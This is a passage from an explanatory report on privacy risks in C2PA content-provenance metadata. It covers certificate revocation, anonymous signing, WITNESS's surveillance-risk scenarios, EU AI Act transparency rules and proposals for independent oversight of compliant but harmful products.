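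### The dispute over revoked certificates

Privacy can also conflict with verification after a photo has been published. If someone steals a camera's signing key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and validators then have to check for the revocation. They could query the issuer each time someone opens a photo, but this would let the issuer learn that a person at a particular internet address was looking at pictures from a particular camera. C2PA recommends fetching confirmation at signing that the certificate has not been revoked, which avoids this disclosure but cannot reveal a theft that the issuer discovers later.

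*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a 2026 critique by Alan Sherman and his co-authors, argues that C2PA weakened verification by limiting checks for revoked certificates to protect privacy. According to the paper, another method would be both more secure and more private. If that is right, C2PA gave up some security unnecessarily.

Software can check for revocation without exposing the viewer. Some web browsers regularly download compact lists of revoked certificates and check them on the user's device, so nobody learns which site prompted the check. The same technique could work for photos, though the lists would have to cover a very large number of cameras, and downloading them would cost more for people who pay for data by the megabyte. The dispute affects witnesses directly, because a forger with a stolen key could produce convincing fakes, and each exposed fake would give officials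 another reason to dismiss genuine footage.

### Trust without identity

A certificate that doesn't name the photographer can still link their pictures to one another. Paquin set out options for private signing in March 2026. In general, a designer can make phones share certificates, give each phone a supply of single-use certificates, or use a cryptographic proof that hides which certificate the phone holds.

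Sharing one key among phones is the simplest option, but if someone extracts the key, revoking it casts doubt on photos from every phone that used it. Single-use certificates prevent viewers from linking two photos by their signatures, and the issuer can revoke them individually. The issuer may still know which phone received which certificates unless it separates device checks from certificate issuance or deletes its records.

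A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a phone prove that a recognised issuer has certified it without revealing the certificate, even to the person checking the signature. This makes revocation harder, because the validator has no certificate number to look up and the phone must also prove that its hidden certificate is not on the revoked list. Since version 2.0, C2PA has allowed only X.509 certificates for signing, so replacing the visible certificate with a proof would require a change to the specification. None of these methods would remove a location or a face from the manifest.

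Apple's Reference Image is another attempt to let people trust a picture without knowing who took it. Gregory praised it in September 2026, with reservations.

### Which changes sources credit to WITNESS

The evidence of WITNESS's influence is strongest for the Guiding Principles, which it helped write. In December 2021, WITNESS reported that C2PA had addressed many of its concerns in the design of version 1.0 and that other members had championed them too, which suggests that WITNESS had real influence but shares the credit. A month later, WITNESS (2022) said it had "successfully advocated" for human-rights perspectives in the earlier Content Authenticity Initiative, while for C2PA it cited its role as co-chair of the Task Force. The conference slides *Human Rights and Standards* (2026) present WITNESS's participation in C2PA as a case study. This is outside recognition of its role, but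 the slides don't attribute any particular clause to it.

Localisation is the clearest case of C2PA filling a gap that the assessment had recorded. But in 2021 the Task Force listed the feature as already planned, so WITNESS may not have prompted it.

Version 2.0 is even harder to credit to WITNESS. It removed human identity from the core specification, which matches WITNESS's long-standing request that trust should not depend on identity. But C2PA's version history attributes the change to a new philosophy and doesn't mention the harm assessment. After the release, self-signed certificates also disappeared from the list of remedies, though the Task Force had offered them as the main technical answer to the exclusion of people without certificates.

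## How people can still be exposed: products, laws and oversight

Version 2.0 removed people's names from C2PA's core specification, but product makers can still add them through the CAWG identity assertion, and governments can order product makers to do so. WITNESS studied both dangers in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which it launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026. The lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, co-chairs C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force.

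The Task Force had rated a long list of harms. This time WITNESS focused on journalists, human-rights defenders and filmmakers, and wrote seven "adversarial scenarios". These are constructed stories in which provenance data works against someone who made or checked a file. About thirty experts reviewed the study, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). A companion research paper contains the technical analysis.

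In one scenario, a government passes a law against disinformation and uses it to find a reporter who has exposed official wrongdoing. In another, a local newsroom publishes an investigation through a foreign partner to hide its involvement, but the provenance record reveals it. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, an account by someone who attended the launch, mentions a person who is refused a job for verifying content that a government found ideologically unwelcome.

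Scenarios like these can test what the specification allows, but not how often it harms people. Such harm is probably rare so far because most content still carries no provenance, as Castellanos and Santos (2026) acknowledge in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*

### The filmmaker's name

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), published on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, reprints much of one scenario. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled production software because her international distributors require it. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country when the software asks for them. Nobody tells her that, by default, the software will attach these details to every file she exports, as a CAWG identity assertion. The switch to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened, and its wording is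 written for people who know the C2PA specifications.

For most of a year this does her no harm. Then she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press-freedom organisation abroad. She doesn't know there are credentials to check, so she exports the file with her name in it.

The software could have behaved differently at four points:

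| Step | What the software did | Safer design | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Collected her details without explaining their use | Explain it and ask for consent | She might refuse, or agree and forget |
| Identity assertion | Added it to every export | Leave it off until she turns it on | No name in the file |
| Settings | Hid the switch behind technical language | Put a plainly worded switch on the main screen | Helps only if she looks for it |
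| Export | Gave no warning | Show her name and ask before signing | She would probably notice |

Only the second change protects her without requiring her to notice or remember anything. Its drawback is that many photographers want credit for their work, and some would forget to turn the assertion on. But they can usually publish a corrected version, while the filmmaker can't make her name private again once someone has read it.

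Leaving the name out may not be enough, because a signing certificate unique to her copy of the software would still link the clip to films she exported under her own name. More sophisticated identity assertions have the same weakness. A cryptographic credential could let a journalist prove her profession while withholding her name, but Paquin points out in *Signer privacy* that the manifest would still need the ordinary certificate-based signature, which is "inescapably linkable".

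The software in the scenario ignores C2PA's guidance on consent and previews, but it could still comply with the specification.

### Identification by software

In another scenario, an organisation that documents war crimes leaves its name out of footage from the conflict zone to protect its field staff. In safer regions it signs its work openly, because tribunals and monitoring bodies value that. All the footage carries the same tool's signature.

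An investigator working for a hostile state looks through the organisation's public archive, which shows that it uses this tool. They then search a service that indexes manifests from across the web and find the same tool signature on the anonymous footage. Because the organisation is known to work in that area, very few other candidates remain.

WITNESS explains the result in terms of an anonymity set, the group of people who could have produced a given record. Suppose 50,000 people worldwide use a capture app, but only three organisations use it in one province during one month. A video with that app's signature, a date and a recognisable landscape then has three likely sources. A popular phone's built-in camera would hide the source far better than a specialist tool. This is awkward for human-rights groups, which often rely on specialist tools because they are designed for dangerous work.

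Publishing repeatedly can be just as revealing. WITNESS describes a state that collects an activist photographer's manifests and uses the times, places and device identifiers to reconstruct her movements over several months. This is possible even if no single file contains anything she would have thought to remove.

### People who check a file

Checking a file can also expose the viewer if their software contacts an outside server that logs the request. WITNESS objects that the C2PA specifications contain no consent mechanism, opt-out or duty to disclose this. In its view, that leaves viewers with less protection than they have against web cookies.

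These logs could matter most soon after a sensitive picture appears. The first people to check a photo of police violence might include the journalist preparing to publish it and the photographer making sure her upload worked. A government that obtained the logs would have a short list of addresses to investigate.

How much a check reveals about the viewer depends on where it takes place. A social platform could check a picture once and show everyone the result. The outside server would then receive only the platform's request, though the platform would still know who had viewed the picture. In January, in comments on EU rules, WITNESS (2026) favoured decentralised checking over a central service. Its stated reason was that people shouldn't have to leave the app they are using, but decentralisation would also prevent one operator from seeing every check.

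### Other assessments and C2PA's answer

The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, reached similar conclusions by a different method. Between October 2023 and June 2025 it studied C2PA's specifications and developers' public discussions, and interviewed experts who had worked on the technology. It focused less than WITNESS on particular attackers and more on where the data can go. Any system that supports C2PA can read the metadata, product makers can invent new kinds of assertion, and commercial or government identity systems can connect to the process. The Forum also found that some creators want their names permanently attached to their work, while others don't want to be identified at all.

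The two studies are not entirely independent, because the World Privacy Forum relied for several of its privacy findings on C2PA's own harms documentation, work that WITNESS had led. But the Forum based its account of how the data moves on the specifications, and that account supports WITNESS's assumption that outsiders could gather manifests in bulk.

Research on newsrooms gives the filmmaker scenario some further support. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* examines how publishers use C2PA and concludes that poor implementation can unintentionally disclose sensitive details of their operations. It warns that field journalists and photographers may be in physical danger if metadata exposes their identity, location or equipment.

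Three engineers at Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, also acknowledged the problem in a conference talk a month before WITNESS's launch, calling provenance "inherently dual-use". Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026) said in *Provenance Without Surveillance* that the metadata that makes content more transparent can also expose a person's identity, device or way of working. They added that the risk varies, and that a fully synthetic image with no user input raises different problems from AI-assisted work. Someone who edits her own photo with AI has an original photo, and perhaps a location, to protect.

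Before either study appeared, C2PA had responded to this concern in *Due Diligence Actions*, its list of remedies: "No sensitive information is required in C2PA workflows." That accurately describes the specification, and the filmmaker's software doesn't contradict it. Her name was in the file because of a choice by the software's maker, and a government could make the same choice for everyone.

### How a law could require names

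The Task Force had already warned of laws that require a name in every manifest. In WITNESS's example, journalists must register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. Such laws would not require C2PA to change its specification, because the identity assertion already exists and C2PA doesn't prohibit anyone from making it compulsory.

C2PA could not easily block this by technical means. A photo agency may have good reasons to require its staff to sign their pictures by name, and WITNESS points out that the agency's manifests would look the same as those produced under the government's order. A rule against all compulsory identity assertions would block the agency's requirement along with the government's.

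WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA credentials without understanding what comes with them. The law might never mention names, but everyone it covered would have to use C2PA software with whatever defaults its makers had chosen. The filmmaker's distributors had the same effect on a small scale when they asked her to use compatible software, though they never asked for her name.

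Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, goes further and considers it "close to inevitable" that governments will add identity requirements once provenance is mandatory. He points to the growing number of laws that make people prove their identity before viewing some content. Those laws show that governments are willing to demand identification online, but they apply to viewers rather than photographers, and he doesn't cite a country that has required photographers to identify themselves through C2PA.

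### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has made the question more pressing, though its transparency rules are narrower than Masnick's headline might suggest. Article 50 covers AI systems and their output. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-detectable form, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking and detection rules (European Commission press release, 2026).

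Article 50 does not require the woman who photographs a police officer with an ordinary camera to attach credentials to her picture. The law could still affect her indirectly if software makers build C2PA into their products to meet the rules for AI and then turn it on for all content.

The distinction becomes less clear when someone edits a real photo with AI. The Commission's guidelines exempt "standard editing" but not "substantial semantic alteration", and Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, complain that the difference depends on subjective judgements in each case. Cropping a picture is exempt, but it is harder to say whether using AI to replace bystanders' faces with synthetic ones, to protect them, would be.

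Companies can follow a Code of Practice to meet their obligations. The Code is voluntary, and the final version came out on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). WITNESS took part in the drafting and commented on each version.

### How, but not who

WITNESS wanted the Code to make companies disclose how content was made without disclosing who made it. Its *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* states that transparency should explain how AI systems operate and must never compromise anonymity or pseudonymity. In January WITNESS compared the information it wanted to a recipe that would list a picture's AI and human ingredients and explain how someone had combined them. It added that "sometimes, it's about knowing the chef". So WITNESS accepts that a name can be useful, but doesn't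 want software to include one by default.

In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) proposed legal wording for this principle that divides the record into two parts. Companies would have to record and keep system provenance, which covers the tools, models and operations involved, and their sequence. Personal or contextual provenance is anything that leads back to an individual, an original source file or identifying circumstances. Companies would leave this out unless the person or organisation with rights over the data chose to include it.

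WITNESS thought such a clause was still needed despite the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law. People disagree about which signed metadata counts as personal data, so companies would interpret the law differently. WITNESS also expected other countries to copy the Code, including some with no equivalent of the GDPR.

WITNESS also found a problem with the draft Code's ban on removing provenance metadata. A company that deleted someone's name to protect them would technically have broken the Code. WITNESS proposed an exception that would let companies remove personal information, but no other provenance metadata, if the person asked or if the company decided that the record didn't need it.

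The war-crimes scenario shows a weakness in this division. The organisation withheld every personal detail, but the investigator still identified the organisation from the tool it used, which is the kind of information WITNESS wanted to make mandatory. The danger is smaller for a commercial image generator with millions of users. "Identifying circumstances" could also be read broadly enough to cover a rare tool, but a company applying the rule automatically would need some way to know when a tool's name could help identify its user.

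The final Code requires signatories to mark content as AI-generated or manipulated, but recording its fuller history is only "encouraged". In its July response, WITNESS (2026) called this its main concern, because people learn little from a bare label about what someone changed. A bare label also reveals less about the person who made the content, and WITNESS had suspected that the drafters made the history optional partly to protect privacy. It thought this trade-off was unnecessary, since a company could record the system's part and leave out the person's. That would protect most personal details, but a record of the tool can sometimes still expose the person who used it.

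WITNESS welcomed the requirement that companies offer free detection tools that respect people's privacy, which should help viewers. It also defended a "right to remain unverified", which will matter to the woman at the protest if audiences come to expect credentials.

Exemptions for the authorities also worry WITNESS. People may leave synthetic content unlabelled when the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Santos and Castellanos fear that countries with weaker safeguards will copy this exemption. Police there could then publish unlabelled fakes while people documenting police abuse face growing pressure to identify themselves.

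### Harmful products that follow the rules

C2PA can refuse to certify a product that breaks its technical requirements. This may not be enough, because a product can meet those requirements and still expose its users, as the filmmaker's software shows. In June 2025 Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory proposed an independent body to examine products that comply with the specification but break the law, fundamentally conflict with C2PA's purpose or violate human-rights principles.

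WITNESS based the proposal on four principles. The body's findings must have practical consequences within the Conformance Program. It must be independent of product makers, certificate issuers and C2PA itself. Its members must come from different regions and have different experiences of the technology. It must work under a public charter, and people must be able to scrutinise its procedures and appeal against its decisions.

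Its strongest sanction would be to recommend that issuers revoke a product's certificates. This would threaten the manufacturer's ability to produce pictures that appear as trusted, which manufacturers value. It could also hurt the people WITNESS wants to protect. If the product were the only cheap phone with C2PA support in a country, its owners could no longer sign new pictures that others would trust. A warning and a deadline for changing the default setting would often do less damage.

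The sanction would be weaker against a government. A manufacturer ordered to include users' names might give up its certificates to keep its access to a large market, and the government could tell local platforms to recognise a national list of issuers instead. The body would have most influence over companies that chose a harmful design for their own convenience, as the maker of the filmmaker's software apparently did.

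Independent oversight also costs money. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory suggest that standards bodies could provide resources and access without controlling the result, but they don't explain who would appoint the oversight body's members or how it could survive if C2PA withdrew its support. They concede that formal oversight may be unnecessary or even counterproductive for some standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has long declined to act as the "Protocol Police". WITNESS argues that C2PA is different because it already decides which products deserve trust.

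The Conformance Program opened in the same month that WITNESS published its proposal. By January 2026 WITNESS was calling C2PA a "gated ecosystem" because of the program, and warning that organisations that use AI tools might find it harder to join than the companies that build them. Certification protects the filmmaker only if the program's requirements cover default settings and consent.

The July 2026 study includes a roadmap of "red lines" and governance mechanisms, which WITNESS wants in place before harm occurs. At the launch, Castellanos said governance innovation was possibly "the most impactful lever we have" and the one people spend the least time on. WITNESS acknowledged in its account of the meeting that the necessary mechanisms did not yet fully exist. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* reports that he urged policymakers, standards bodies and companies to build these mechanisms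 with civil society while the technology is still taking shape.
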